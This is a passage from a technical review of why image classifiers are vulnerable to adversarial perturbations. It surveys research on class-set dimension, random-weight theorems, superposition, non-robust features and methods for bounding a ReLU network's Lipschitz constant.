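If high dimension makes networks fragile, more robust networks should have class sets of lower dimension. Salvatore and colleagues tested this on 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, a public ranking by robust accuracy. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly after the strongest known searches for perturbations within a fixed size. As robust accuracy rose, the dimension fell clearly, to a participation ratio of about 250 for the most robust networks, and the squared distance from random noise to the class set rose from near zero to about 600. A smaller set of ImageNet networks showed the same trends. The paper plots these relationships but gives no correlation coefficients.

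Samples from the class sets with the lowest dimension also looked the most natural. In a network with 71% robust accuracy, the sets for horse, dog and deer had participation ratios of 140, 133 and 80, and some samples were recognisable animals. In a network with 43% robust accuracy, the ratios ranged from 1,397 to 3,016 and the samples looked like noise.

An earlier paper, *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?* (Fort, Cubuk and colleagues, 2022), found a relationship in the opposite direction. It searched random slices of image space through training images for inputs in a class set, meaning inputs that the network assigned to a chosen class with 50% probability. A flat set of dimension k usually meets a random slice of dimension s in a 3,072-dimensional space once k + s reaches 3,072, so the smallest slice containing such an input gives an estimate of the class set's dimension.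 Every CIFAR-10 class set had more than 3,000 dimensions by this method. Networks with higher-dimensional class sets were more robust to random noise and to 15 common kinds of image corruption. Larger training sets and wider networks also raised the dimension, whereas training on random labels lowered it.

These results do not directly contradict each other, because resistance to noise differs from resistance to a search for perturbations that cause misclassification, and most of the variation in the 2022 study came from ordinary training choices. But they show that low dimension does not accompany every kind of robustness. Averaging the predictions of several networks improved accuracy and lowered the dimension, so dimension does not track accuracy consistently either.

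The 90% threshold may also confound the 2026 correlation. Ordinary networks often give more than 95% probability to CIFAR-10 images they classify correctly, but robust networks give only 60% to 70%. A fixed threshold therefore selects images for the robust networks that are unusually extreme for those networks. Rescaling a network's scores would also change which images pass the threshold, without changing any labels. Repeating the measurements after matching the networks' confidence would show how much of the correlation is due to their difference in confidence.

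Tanay and Griffin's images with a black or white right half show that a high-dimensional class set does not necessarily make a classifier fragile. Their linear classifier gives each class about half of a 10,000-dimensional cube. A random noise image is typically only about 0.3 from the boundary, but the real images are about 35 from it, because all 5,000 pixels on the right have to turn grey to reach it. The distance from noise to the boundary can therefore be a poor guide to the distance from real images. For the truck class, Salvatore and colleagues found that the two distances were strongly correlated across their networks, with natural images slightly closer, so noise seems to be a reasonable substitute in that case.

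None of the 18 networks was trained to have class sets of lower dimension. Adversarial training pushes the boundary away from the training images, which could lower the measured dimension as a side effect. Testing whether dimension has an effect of its own would require reducing it directly and then searching again for adversarial examples.

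## Small networks in which the suspected cause can be varied

In a large trained classifier, the shape of the boundary, the size of the weights and the dimension of the class sets all change together, so it is hard to tell which of them makes the network easy to fool. Some researchers therefore study networks that are simple enough to analyse exactly, or small enough to train many times with one thing changed. Their results suggest that some of the steepness of the input-output mapping is already present in a network's initial random weights, and that training may not remove it in directions where the training images do not vary. Other experiments suggest that packing many features into few dimensions may also make networks easy to fool.

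### Random weights

An untrained network's labels are meaningless, so "fooling" it only means changing the sign of its output. A very small change to the input is enough.

A linear function with random weights shows why. Suppose an input x has d coordinates of typical size 1, so its length is √d. With the usual starting weights, which have a variance of 1/d, the output w · x and the length of the weight vector are both typically about 1, so a move of about 1 along that vector brings the output to zero. For an input of any length, the distance is about

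‖x‖/√d.

In high dimensions, a random weight vector is nearly perpendicular to any particular input, so the input lies close to the plane where the output is zero. For an image, ‖x‖/√d is the root mean square of the pixel values, often about 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. A change of that length, spread evenly over all the pixel values, shifts each by 2.3 grey levels on CIFAR-10 and by a third of a grey level on a 224 × 224 photograph.

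Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ2 Adversarial Perturbations*, proved that moving an input this distance, up to a logarithmic factor, is enough to flip the sign of the output in most random ReLU networks in which every layer is much narrower than the one before. Following the gradient from the input produces the flip. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, showed that one gradient step is enough in networks with a single, wide hidden layer that has somewhat more neurons than inputs but not exponentially many. Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, extended the result to any fixed number of layers, and *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) covers activation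 functions other than the ReLU.

The ReLU makes little difference to the linear argument. A ReLU network's gradient changes only when a neuron switches on or off. With one wide hidden layer, a neuron's input typically has size 1, and a step of length 1 changes it by about 1/√d, where d is the input dimension. For CIFAR-10-sized inputs, only around one neuron in a hundred switches during the step, so the gradient changes little. Bubeck and colleagues regard their theorems as confirming Goodfellow and colleagues' linear explanation.

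The multi-layer proof requires layers far wider than those of any network that could be built. Even with one hidden layer, every width must exceed roughly the 240th power of the logarithm of the largest width. The theorem therefore describes how the distance shrinks as inputs and layers grow, but gives no usable figure for a real network. Bartlett and colleagues also prove that the effect disappears in sufficiently deep random networks, because their output is nearly the same for every input.

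Image classifiers are often convolutional, and their weights are less random because the same filter applies at every position. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks* (2025) proved that these networks also have adversarial examples, but at a greater distance than ‖x‖/√d. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, reduced the distance to that order and showed that one gradient step finds the perturbation with at least 95% probability. Their proof requires a fixed depth, layers that do not widen too much from one to the next, and a smooth activation function, which excludes the ReLU but allows smoothed versions of it.

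In these theorems, the vulnerability to small perturbations comes from the weights rather than, as in the concentration results, from the spread of the data. Daniely and Schacham point out that their theorem holds for any distribution of inputs, so it applies even to tasks that some other classifier could solve robustly.

Small perturbations can also change a trained network's output label. Daniely and Schacham trained networks with two to eight layers to tell even digits from odd ones, after scaling every digit to a length of 28, so that ‖x‖/√d was 1. For most of 1,000 digits, gradient descent found a change of label within a few units, which is more than ‖x‖/√d but small compared with the digit's length. Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether trained networks are fragile for the same reason as random ones.

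### Directions in which the training data do not vary

The corner pixels of an MNIST digit are always black, with a value of zero. A weight that multiplies such a pixel has no effect on the output during training, so it keeps its random starting value. If someone later brightens the pixel, the weight starts to affect the output.

Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, extended this reasoning to every direction in which the data do not vary. Their network has m hidden neurons and computes

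N(x) = Σ uᵢ · max(0, wᵢ · x),

where the sign of N(x) gives the class. Each uᵢ is fixed at 1/√m or −1/√m, and training adjusts only the weight vectors wᵢ. All the training inputs lie in a flat subspace P through the origin, which leaves ℓ directions perpendicular to it.

Each step of gradient descent changes wᵢ by a weighted sum of training inputs:

wᵢ ← wᵢ + η · uᵢ · Σ cⱼxⱼ.

Here η is the step size, and cⱼ depends on the label of input xⱼ and on the network's error on it. If xⱼ does not activate the neuron, cⱼ is zero. Every xⱼ lies in P, so the sum does too, and the part of wᵢ perpendicular to P never changes during training. That part does not affect the training loss either, because it contributes nothing to wᵢ · xⱼ.

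The slope perpendicular to the data follows from this. At a data point x₀, the gradient of the output is the sum of uᵢwᵢ over the k neurons that are active there. In each perpendicular direction, that is a sum of k independent random numbers with variance 1/(md), so the ℓ directions together give a squared length of about kℓ/(md). Melamed and colleagues prove that the length is at least

√(kℓ/(2md))

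with a probability of at least 1 − e^(−ℓ/16). Suppose that half the neurons are active and the data occupy 32 of 784 dimensions. The typical perpendicular slope is then about 0.69. If the output is 4, which corresponds to a probability of 98% for the winning class, and the slope stays the same along the way, a change of length 6 would flip the label. The input itself has a length of about 28 if its coordinates have a typical size of 1.

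A steep slope at one point does not guarantee that the label flips, so a second theorem constructs a perturbation that flips it. This perturbation combines the perpendicular weights of all neurons, with signs that weaken the neurons supporting the current class and strengthen those opposing it. Its direction depends only on the input's class, much like the universal perturbations for ImageNet networks. However, the proof requires ℓ to be at least 32(m − 1)log(m²d), which allows at most eight hidden neurons for inputs the size of a CIFAR-10 image. Melamed and colleagues consider this a limitation of their proof technique.

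If leftover initial weights cause the steepness, smaller initial weights should reduce it, because the perpendicular slope is proportional to their size. With 784 inputs, making the initial weights 40 times smaller than usual reduces the slope to at most 0.036. At that slope, reversing the sign of even an output of 1 requires a perpendicular change about as long as the input itself.

Another remedy is weight decay, here a penalty of ½λ times the sum of the squared weights (ℓ2 regularisation). Each training step then multiplies the perpendicular weights by 1 − ηλ, because the training loss has no gradient with respect to them. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.001, they shrink by a factor of 40 in about 37,000 steps. The weights within P shrink too, but the gradient of the training loss restores those needed to fit the data.

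Melamed and colleagues tested the first remedy, smaller initial weights, on a three-layer network and MNIST digits reduced to 32 dimensions. As they divided the first layer's initial weights by larger factors, a gradient search had to make larger changes to 200 digits to alter the network's labels for them. When the search was confined to the 32 dimensions of the data, the size of the changes needed stayed about the same. Since only the initial weights differed, this is good evidence that their size caused this network's extra fragility to changes outside those dimensions.

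The same mechanism may explain some of the results on enlarged images. Digits enlarged from 28 × 28 to 84 × 84 by copying pixels occupy only 784 of 7,056 dimensions, so training does not change the weights in the other 6,272. This may be why weight decay helped so much in Galloway and colleagues' experiments.

Photographs lie only approximately in a flat subspace. In CIFAR-10, 216 of the 3,072 directions account for 95% of the variance, and the rest account for 5%. Training does correct the weights in those other directions, but slowly, because the corrections are proportional to how much the images vary there.

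### The dimpled manifold

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel had already proposed a similar account for curved data in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021). They assume that natural images lie near a manifold, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than image space. On their account, the decision boundary moves close to the whole surface early in training and runs nearly parallel to it. It then develops shallow dimples that put each training image on the correct side. The shortest way across the boundary is perpendicular to the surface, which would explain why adversarial perturbations look like noise and not like the other class.

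The two accounts explain the steepness differently. Shamir and colleagues suggest that networks develop steep slopes perpendicular to the surface because shallow dimples are then enough to fit the labels. In the flat-subspace model, training cannot change the perpendicular weights, so the steepness remains from initialization.

For a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, the average distance from test images to the boundary fell quickly during the first few passes through the training data and then fluctuated. This is consistent with the boundary moving towards the images, but it does not show that the boundary runs parallel to the image surface. Shamir and colleagues also approximated that surface with an autoencoder and split adversarial perturbations into a part along the surface and a part perpendicular to it. In their examples, the perpendicular part nearly changed the label by itself. The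 part along the surface was small and barely affected the scores, but it looked meaningful; in one case it began to open the loops of an 8 to make a 2.

Some adversarial examples lie on the manifold, as in the task with two concentric spheres, so perpendicular directions cannot explain them all. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, made images of the letters A to J from 1,000 fonts, with random shifts, rotations and other distortions, so they knew the manifold exactly. Ordinary adversarial examples lay off the manifold, in directions almost perpendicular to it. But when they searched only over the distortions, they found misclassified letters on the manifold. These were harder to find and usually required larger changes to the pixels. Stutz and colleagues regard them as ordinary generalisation errors, which better training on the same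 kind of data would reduce.

It is unclear how much these examples matter for photographs. *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (Xiao, Yang and colleagues, 2022) reports that attacks along the manifold succeeded more often than attacks off it, for both ordinary and adversarially trained networks. Shamir and colleagues found that the off-manifold examples were much closer to the original images than the on-manifold ones. Nobody knows the true manifold of natural images, so both groups had to approximate it, which may explain the disagreement.

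### More features than dimensions

Researchers who study the inner workings of networks often assume that a layer represents each property of the input, or feature, as a direction in the space of its outputs. A layer with 20 neurons has only 20 perpendicular directions, but it can represent 100 features if their directions are not all perpendicular, which works well when few features are present at once. This arrangement is called superposition, and the effect of one feature on the reading of another is called interference.

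Suppose a layer with two neurons represents three features, A, B and C, as arrows of length 1 at angles of 0°, 120° and 270°. The overlap of two arrows is the cosine of the angle between them, which is −0.5 for A and B, 0 for A and C, and −0.87 for B and C. The layer multiplies each arrow by the amount of its feature (a, b or c) and adds up the results. The network then reads each feature by projecting the total onto that feature's arrow:

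- reading of A = a − 0.5b
- reading of B = b − 0.5a − 0.87c
- reading of C = c − 0.87b

If only one feature is present, it gets the highest reading. For an input with a = 0.5, b = 0 and c = 0.6, the readings are 0.5, −0.77 and 0.6, so the network correctly picks C as the strongest feature. Raising b to 0.3 changes the readings to 0.35, −0.47 and 0.34, and the network picks A, although c is still larger than a. If the three arrows were perpendicular, b could not affect the comparison between A and C.

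With more features, an attacker can exploit many small overlaps at once. If 100 arrows are spread evenly in 20 dimensions, the squared overlaps between any one arrow and the rest add up to 100/20 − 1, or 4. A change of total length ε to the other 99 features can then shift the remaining feature's reading by 2ε.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this idea on a toy network that compresses 100 features into 20 neurons and tries to reconstruct them. They varied superposition by changing how rare the features were in the data, because the network packs in more features when each one is rarer. Across 30 networks, the damage that a small adversarial change could do to the reconstruction generally grew with the number of features per dimension, but it dipped where the network arranged its features in opposite pairs.

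They also tested the reverse direction by training the toy networks on adversarial inputs. This reduced the number of features per dimension, and in a pair of networks that they compared closely, the robust one had half as much interference on average. Robust networks were often even more robust than expected from their level of superposition, so something besides the number of features per dimension must also affect robustness. The first experiment changed the inputs as well as the superposition, although Gorton and Lewis argue that this should have weakened the trend.

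For a real network, Gorton and Lewis used versions of ResNet18 trained on ImageNet to resist perturbations of different sizes. Nobody can count the features in such a network directly, so they trained sparse autoencoders, which try to reconstruct a layer's outputs from a small number of active features. For a given number of active features, the reconstruction was better for more robust networks. They take this as a sign of less superposition, but it could also mean that the layer outputs of robust networks vary in fewer directions. They could not change the superposition in ResNet18, so they could not test whether reducing it would make the network more robust.

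Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, examined the perturbations themselves in a toy network that receives evidence for several classes, compresses it into a layer with fewer dimensions than classes, and picks one class. The correct answer is the class with the most evidence, so they can tell whether a changed input should keep its label. In theory, the most effective attack changes each piece of evidence in proportion to the overlap between the vector representing its class and the difference between the vectors of the two competing classes. The changes found by gradient search had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 to this prediction, where 1 means the same direction and random changes score 0. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the toy network is linear, and a gradient search on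 a linear network should find roughly that direction however the features are arranged.

Stevinson and colleagues' result on transfer is more informative. When correlations in the training data led separately trained networks to arrange their features in the same way, the success rate of attacks transferred between them rose from 5% to 98%. This may explain the transfer that Szegedy and colleagues saw between networks with no training images in common. Stevinson and colleagues also report that attacks on vision transformers with a narrow layer before the output had the predicted structure. They conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary. The linear classifier of 3s and 7s is vulnerable without superposition, since it has no hidden layer in which to pack features.

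### Non-robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, look for the cause in the data. They define non-robust features as patterns that help predict the label but that small perturbations can disrupt. People may never notice these patterns, but a network trained only for accuracy benefits from using them.

Ilyas and colleagues altered training images until a network assigned them to a chosen wrong class, then relabelled them with that class. A picture that still looked like a dog might now be labelled "cat". They trained a new network on these images alone, and it still did well on ordinary test images. The perturbations therefore seem to have contained patterns that also occur in pictures of real cats. Shamir and colleagues explain the result geometrically. The altered images lie just across the first network's decision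 boundary, so a new boundary fitted to their new labels ends up close to the old one.

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the experiment with similar results but found that some adversarial examples do not use non-robust features. They made examples that fooled one network but not other copies of it trained from different random weights. Random crops, flips, small rotations and colour changes restored the original label for 86% of these, whereas ordinary adversarial examples kept the wrong label 95% of the time after the same changes. Crawford and colleagues called the fragile kind "adversarial bugs" and found that they make up a sizeable share of successful attacks when the perturbation is very small. When the perturbation is larger, most attacks use non-robust features.

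Non-robust features and superposition are compatible explanations, because one concerns which patterns a network uses and the other how it stores them. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, proposes that adversarial training makes a network drop its non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to pack into the same space. The test used the same kind of toy network, with 30 strong "robust" features multiplied by 6 and 70 weak "non-robust" ones multiplied by 0.2. Adversarially trained networks dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four levels of sparsity. Ordinarily trained networks dropped none at the two highest levels.

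However, the set-up makes this outcome likely. The attacks could change an input by 10% of the average input length. That change is 1 or more, while a weak feature never exceeds 0.2, so an attack could outweigh any weak feature and the network lost little by ignoring it. The toy task also has no labels to predict, so "non-robust" here just means weak, whereas a non-robust feature in a photograph may be one of the most useful clues to the class.

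### Feature compression

A network can also be fragile because it uses only a small part of the evidence in its input. *Trust but Verify* (2019) argued that fragility follows whenever a classifier compresses a high-dimensional input into a few numbers before deciding. In *Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility in neural networks*, Gao, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved that the smallest change that fools a network can be only 1/√d as large as the smallest that fools the best possible classifier for the same task, where d is the number of input dimensions. They report a close match between this result and trained networks, including some for ImageNet.

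A simple example shows how such a factor can arise. Suppose every pixel is 1 in images of one class and −1 in images of the other. A classifier that adds up all d pixels changes its label only after a change of length √d. A classifier that uses only one pixel is just as accurate on these images, but a change of length 1 can change its label. The argument applies to a network only to the extent that the network ignores evidence in this way.

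## Calculating how steep a ReLU network can be

The slopes of small networks are fairly easy to calculate. For a large trained network, researchers can usually only find lower and upper bounds on the Lipschitz constant, and these can be many orders of magnitude apart. A network with two hidden neurons shows why the simplest upper bound is too high.

### The absolute value of a number

The absolute value |x| equals ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). A positive x passes through the first neuron, a negative x passes through the second, and the output layer adds the results. The slope is −1 to the left of zero and 1 to the right, so the Lipschitz constant is 1. Szegedy and colleagues calculated an upper limit on this constant for AlexNet by multiplying the layers' spectral norms, a method that gives 2 for the network here.

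The first layer turns a change of t in the input into the pair (t, −t), which is √2 times as long. The output layer adds the two entries, which stretches a change by at most √2, when the entries are equal. Multiplying the two factors gives 2, but no change to x is stretched by both. If x is positive, the second neuron is off, so the output layer receives (t, 0), which has the same length as t. The entries of this pair are not equal, so the output layer does not stretch it by √2, and their sum is t.

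Ten of these blocks in a row still compute |x|, since taking the absolute value again changes nothing. The true constant stays at 1, but the product doubles with each block and reaches 1,024.

Each weight matrix stretches one input direction most and sends it to some output direction. Scaman and Virmaux (2018) explain in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* that the product of these maximum stretches equals the network's maximum steepness only if every ReLU layer turns one matrix's output direction into the direction the next matrix stretches most. A ReLU layer can do little to align the two directions because it can only switch entries off. If the directions are random and the layer is wide, at best about 1/π of the stretch carries over. If each matrix also has a single dominant direction, the product for a network with five weight matrices and four ReLU layers is too high by a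 factor of about π⁴, or 97. Designers can build networks for which the product is nearly exact, but ordinary training does not produce them.

The limit is looser still for residual networks. Each block adds a correction to its input, and Luo and colleagues prove that the constant of a sum is at most the sum of the constants. A block whose correction has a constant of 1 therefore gets a limit of 1 + 1 = 2, even if the correction partly cancels the input. ResNet-50 has 16 such blocks, so its limit would be 2^16 = 65,536 even if every correction had a constant of only 1.

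The gap also appears in networks with random weights. *Optimal estimates for the ℓ^p-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* (Dirksen, Finke and colleagues, 2025) proves that in very wide fully connected networks without offsets, the true ℓ2 constant grows with the number of hidden layers h only as √(1 + ln h), up to a fixed factor. Going from one hidden layer to a hundred multiplies this expression by 2.4. By contrast, each square weight matrix has a spectral norm of about 2.8, so every ten extra layers multiply the product of the norms by about 33,000.

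The theorem requires a width of at least about d·h⁶·(1 + ln h), where d is the number of inputs and h is the number of hidden layers. For CIFAR-10 images and ten hidden layers, that is around ten billion neurons per layer, times an unspecified constant. For networks with offsets, the proven upper limit grows roughly as √h, still far more slowly than the product does.

### One slope for each linear region

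In a ReLU network, every neuron is either on or off for a given input. Inputs that share the same on-off pattern form a linear region. Within each region, the Jacobian is constant and equals the product of the weight matrices after the rows for switched-off neurons are set to zero. The network's exact Lipschitz constant is the largest spectral norm among these Jacobians. The absolute-value network has two regions, with slopes of −1 and 1.

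The Jacobian does not exist on the border between regions. *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (Jordan and Dimakis, 2020) uses the generalised Jacobian there, which contains the Jacobians of the neighbouring regions and all their weighted averages. For |x| at zero, it contains every slope from −1 to 1. An average can't be steeper than the steepest slope in it, so including the borders never raises the maximum slope.

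The ReLU's kink at zero can cause software to compute the wrong slope. For example, the function 2x − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) equals x, so its slope is 1 everywhere. PyTorch, a standard software library for neural networks, treats the slope of the ReLU at zero as 0 and so returns a slope of 2 at x = 0. Jordan and Dimakis prove that this kind of error is impossible for almost every choice of weights.

The number of regions makes this calculation difficult. A digit classifier with three hidden layers of 128 neurons has 2³⁸⁴ possible on-off patterns, or more than 10¹¹⁵. Many of these don't occur for any input, but ruling them out is itself a large calculation.

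Scaman and Virmaux prove that computing the exact ℓ2 Lipschitz constant is NP-hard even for a network with only two weight matrices and one ReLU layer between them. They show that a fast method for all such networks could also quickly minimize any concave quadratic function on a high-dimensional cube, which was already known to be NP-hard.

Approximating the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ constants is also hard. Jordan and Dimakis relate them to the problem of finding the largest set of points in a graph with no two linked. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no fast method can guarantee an answer within a factor almost as large as the size of the network. Both results concern the hardest possible networks, so the networks people train may be easier.

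### Exact search

Jordan and Dimakis's own method, LipMIP, finds the exact ℓ1 or ℓ∞ constant of a ReLU network with one output, over a chosen region with flat sides. It gives each neuron a variable a, which is 1 when the neuron is on and 0 when it is off. Backpropagation multiplies the number g that passes back through a neuron by a. This product is not linear, but if g always lies between known limits l and u, four linear inequalities can replace it:

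l·a ≤ y ≤ u·a and g − u(1 − a) ≤ y ≤ g − l(1 − a).

The inequalities force y to be 0 when a is 0 and to equal g when a is 1. The gradient calculation thus becomes a list of linear inequalities in which some variables must be 0 or 1. This is a mixed-integer program, and general-purpose solvers can search for its maximum without trying every pattern, because they discard whole groups of patterns that cannot give a larger value than the best one found so far.

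In the worst case, the running time is still exponential in the size of the network, but if someone stops the search early, the solver provides a valid upper limit. Jordan and Dimakis do not expect the method to handle the largest image classifiers. They value it partly because it gives exact answers for small networks, which researchers can use to check faster methods.

### Faster upper limits

Even the simple product requires the spectral norm of every layer. Scaman and Virmaux compute it by power iteration, which multiplies a random vector by the weight matrix W and then by its transpose, rescales the result to length one, and repeats. Each round turns the vector toward the direction that W stretches most. If the two largest stretches are 3 and 2, the vector's component along the first direction grows relative to its component along the second by a factor of 9/4 per round, or about 3,300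 over ten rounds.

For a convolutional layer, power iteration can estimate the norm without building the full matrix W. Each round computes WᵀWx, which is the gradient of ½‖Wx‖² with respect to x, so backpropagation can carry it out. With too few rounds, the estimate is slightly below the true norm, so a strict guarantee must allow for this error.

To tighten the product, Scaman and Virmaux proposed SeqLip, which takes the weight matrices in neighbouring pairs and looks for the on-off pattern of the neurons between them that produces the largest stretch. For the ten absolute-value blocks, the result is exactly 1. Trying every pattern takes twice as long with each extra neuron in a layer, so for wide layers they use a gradient search over the patterns instead. Its error was at most 1% wherever they could check it. But the search can miss the worst pattern and give a number that is too low,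 so this version is no longer a guaranteed upper limit.

LipSDP, which Fazlyab and colleagues introduced in 2019, considers all the layers together. It uses the fact that a ReLU's output moves in the same direction as its input, and no further. Suppose the input of the absolute-value network changes by t, and the outputs of its hidden neurons change by a and b. Then a lies between 0 and t, and b lies between 0 and −t, so a(t − a) and b(−t − b) can't be negative. The network's output changes by a + b, and

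t² − (a + b)² = (t − a + b)² + 2a(t − a) + 2b(−t − b).

No term on the right can be negative, so the output never changes by more than t. This proves that the Lipschitz constant is at most 1 without listing regions. The proof depends on multiplying the last two terms by 2. For a larger network, LipSDP searches for the multipliers that prove the lowest upper bound on the Lipschitz constant. This search is a semidefinite program, an optimisation in which a matrix built from the weights and multipliers must have no negative eigenvalues.

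### A smaller region and a chain of smaller problems

The matrix in LipSDP has a row for every input and every hidden neuron, so it quickly becomes too large to handle. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025) splits the problem into a chain of small ones, solving for one layer at a time and passing a summary matrix to the next. It also restricts the calculation to a ball around a chosen input. If a neuron's input stays positive throughout the ball, its slope is exactly 1, and if it stays negative, the slope is 0. Knowing these slopes lowers the limits for later layers, which can determine the slopes of more neurons.

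They compared 13 methods on random ReLU networks with five inputs and two outputs. The table gives some of the upper limits on steepness for networks with 40 neurons per layer. LipSDP can use a separate multiplier for each neuron or, to save time, one for each layer. The local limits apply to inputs within a ball of radius 1, and the others apply to all inputs.

| Method | 5 layers | 10 layers | 15 layers | 20 layers | 25 layers |
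|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product of spectral norms | 24.3 | 81.7 | 1,209 | 5,187 | 24,404 |
| LipSDP, one multiplier per layer | 5.54 | 3.80 | 10.1 | 10.9 | 9.57 |
| LipSDP, one multiplier per neuron | 3.77 | 1.95 | 3.91 | 3.19 | 2.11 |
| ECLipsE-Gen-Local, most accurate version | 4.57 | 2.07 | 6.21 | 0.17 | 1.32 |
| ECLipsE-Gen-Local, fastest version | 7.89 | 7.80 | 31.8 | 42.8 | 62.4 |
| Time for LipSDP, per layer | 2.0 s | 6.8 s | 13.9 s | 32.2 s | 58.7 s |
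| Time for LipSDP, per neuron | 7.4 s | 7.2 s | 21.2 s | 51.1 s | 97.7 s |

At 25 layers, the product is more than 11,000 times the limit that LipSDP proves with one multiplier per neuron. SeqLip gave values between the two. With ten neurons per layer and 20 layers, it gave 420, compared with 12,360 for the product and 4.9 for LipSDP. With 20 neurons per layer, it did not finish within ten minutes.

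LipSDP with one multiplier per neuron, a global method, gave a smaller upper bound than the most accurate version of ECLipsE-Gen-Local on 11 of the 20 networks in this test, even though the true constant within a ball cannot exceed the constant for the whole space. Splitting the problem into layers evidently loses some accuracy, and using information about the region does not always make up for the loss. The local method does much better when the network is nearly flat inside the ball, as in the 20-layer example.

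Its main advantage is on deeper networks. Xu and Sivaranjani describe LipSDP's running time as exponential in the number of layers, but their measurements look closer to cubic growth, with about a sevenfold increase between 10 and 20 layers. On networks with 30 to 70 layers, the full version of LipSDP exceeded a one-hour limit, so they split each network into ten-layer pieces and multiplied the results. The most accurate local method gave limits up to a billion times lower than this split version did, in roughly similar time. Part of that difference arises because the local limits apply only to a small ball of inputs, while LipSDP's apply to the whole input space.

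The local limit also becomes tighter as the ball shrinks. For one 30-layer network with 128 neurons per layer, the product was 3.07 × 10¹⁰ and the slope at the centre of the ball was 0.0015. The most accurate version of the limit approached that slope once the radius was small enough, with a sharp drop at a radius of 1/25.

Xu and Sivaranjani also tested an MNIST classifier with three hidden layers of 128 neurons, trained with a penalty on the Jacobian. Its product of norms was 236. When they used the local limits instead of this product in the inequality between margin and boundary distance, the radius within which they could guarantee the label was on average 6.1 times as large. The network also had smaller local limits than one trained without the penalty, and a gradient search changed fewer of its labels at every perturbation size they tried.

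### Lower estimates from sampled slopes

A lower bound is much easier to compute, because the steepest slope is at least as large as the slope at any input. Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, computed the spectral norm of the Jacobian at many training examples and took the largest. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the product of layer norms was about 40 orders of magnitude larger than this bound. Even before training, the product was about 10²⁷.

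To see which end of this range was closer to the truth, they trained a network on a problem small enough to check thoroughly, separating three overlapping clusters of points on a plane. The steepest slope was 135.8 at a training point and 144.2 among a million points spread over the whole square, while the product was 389.1. The training points gave a good estimate because the output changed fastest near the decision boundary, and some of them lay close to it.

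Unlike a square, the space of possible images is too large to cover with a million points. So for ResNet-18 on ImageNet, Khromov and Singh took the 1,000 training images with the steepest slopes and made a million blends of them. The slopes at the blends were larger, but by less than a factor of 2. Adversarially altered CIFAR-10 images also raised the lower estimate only slightly.

This is good evidence that the networks are not astronomically steep near real images. It is weaker evidence about the rest of image space. A search for adversarial examples looks for a high loss, not a steep slope, so a search that directly maximised the slope would be a stronger test. Each ImageNet Jacobian has 1,000 rows and 150,528 columns, and computing one for every training image would take nearly as much computation as training the network, so the researchers used 200,000 images for ResNet-50.

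CLEVER, a method Weng and colleagues introduced in 2018, estimates the steepest slope near an image from a limited sample. It draws batches of random points from a ball around the image and records the largest gradient length in each batch. It then fits a distribution from extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, to these lengths and uses the upper end of that distribution as its estimate of the local Lipschitz constant. Dividing the margin by this number gives an estimated distance to the decision boundary.

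Ian Goodfellow objected the same year that an estimate of a lower bound is not itself a lower bound, and that gradient masking can make the estimate far too large. Gradient masking occurs when the gradient no longer helps a search find errors that are still nearby. For example, if a classifier first rounds every pixel value to a few levels, its gradient is zero at almost every point. The sampled slopes are then zero and the estimated distance is as large as the method allows, but a small change that pushes pixels over a rounding threshold can still alter the label. Rounding makes the scores discontinuous, so CLEVER's theory does not strictly apply. The theory would apply if each jump were replaced with a very narrow continuous rise, but random samples would still usually miss the rises.

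The location of the linear regions also affects what sampling can find. In 2024, Humayun and colleagues measured how densely the regions are packed around different inputs during training. Late in training, the regions moved away from the training examples and gathered near the decision boundary, which left the network closer to linear around the examples. The slope can change in more places where there are more borders between regions, although neighbouring regions can have almost the same slope. The steepest slopes may therefore lie some way from the training images, and the largest slope found at a training image would then underestimate the network's maximum.

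### How the slope changes with training, width and label noise

Training makes networks steeper. Khromov and Singh trained fully connected networks on MNIST1D, a small set of one-dimensional signals modelled on handwritten digits. With 256 neurons per layer, the lower estimate rose 63-fold during training and the product rose 66-fold. With 65,536 neurons per layer, they rose 40-fold and 10-fold, respectively. The final slope therefore depends much more on training than on the initial weights, even in a very wide network.

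Some of this growth is probably harmless, because once a network classifies every training image correctly, training can still lower the cross-entropy loss by scaling up all the scores. This raises the Lipschitz constant without moving the decision boundary. However, the constant also grew when Khromov and Singh trained with squared error, which gives the scores fixed targets. In *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks*, Luo (2025) analyses the product of norms as a random process driven by training and derives that it grows without limit as training nears convergence.

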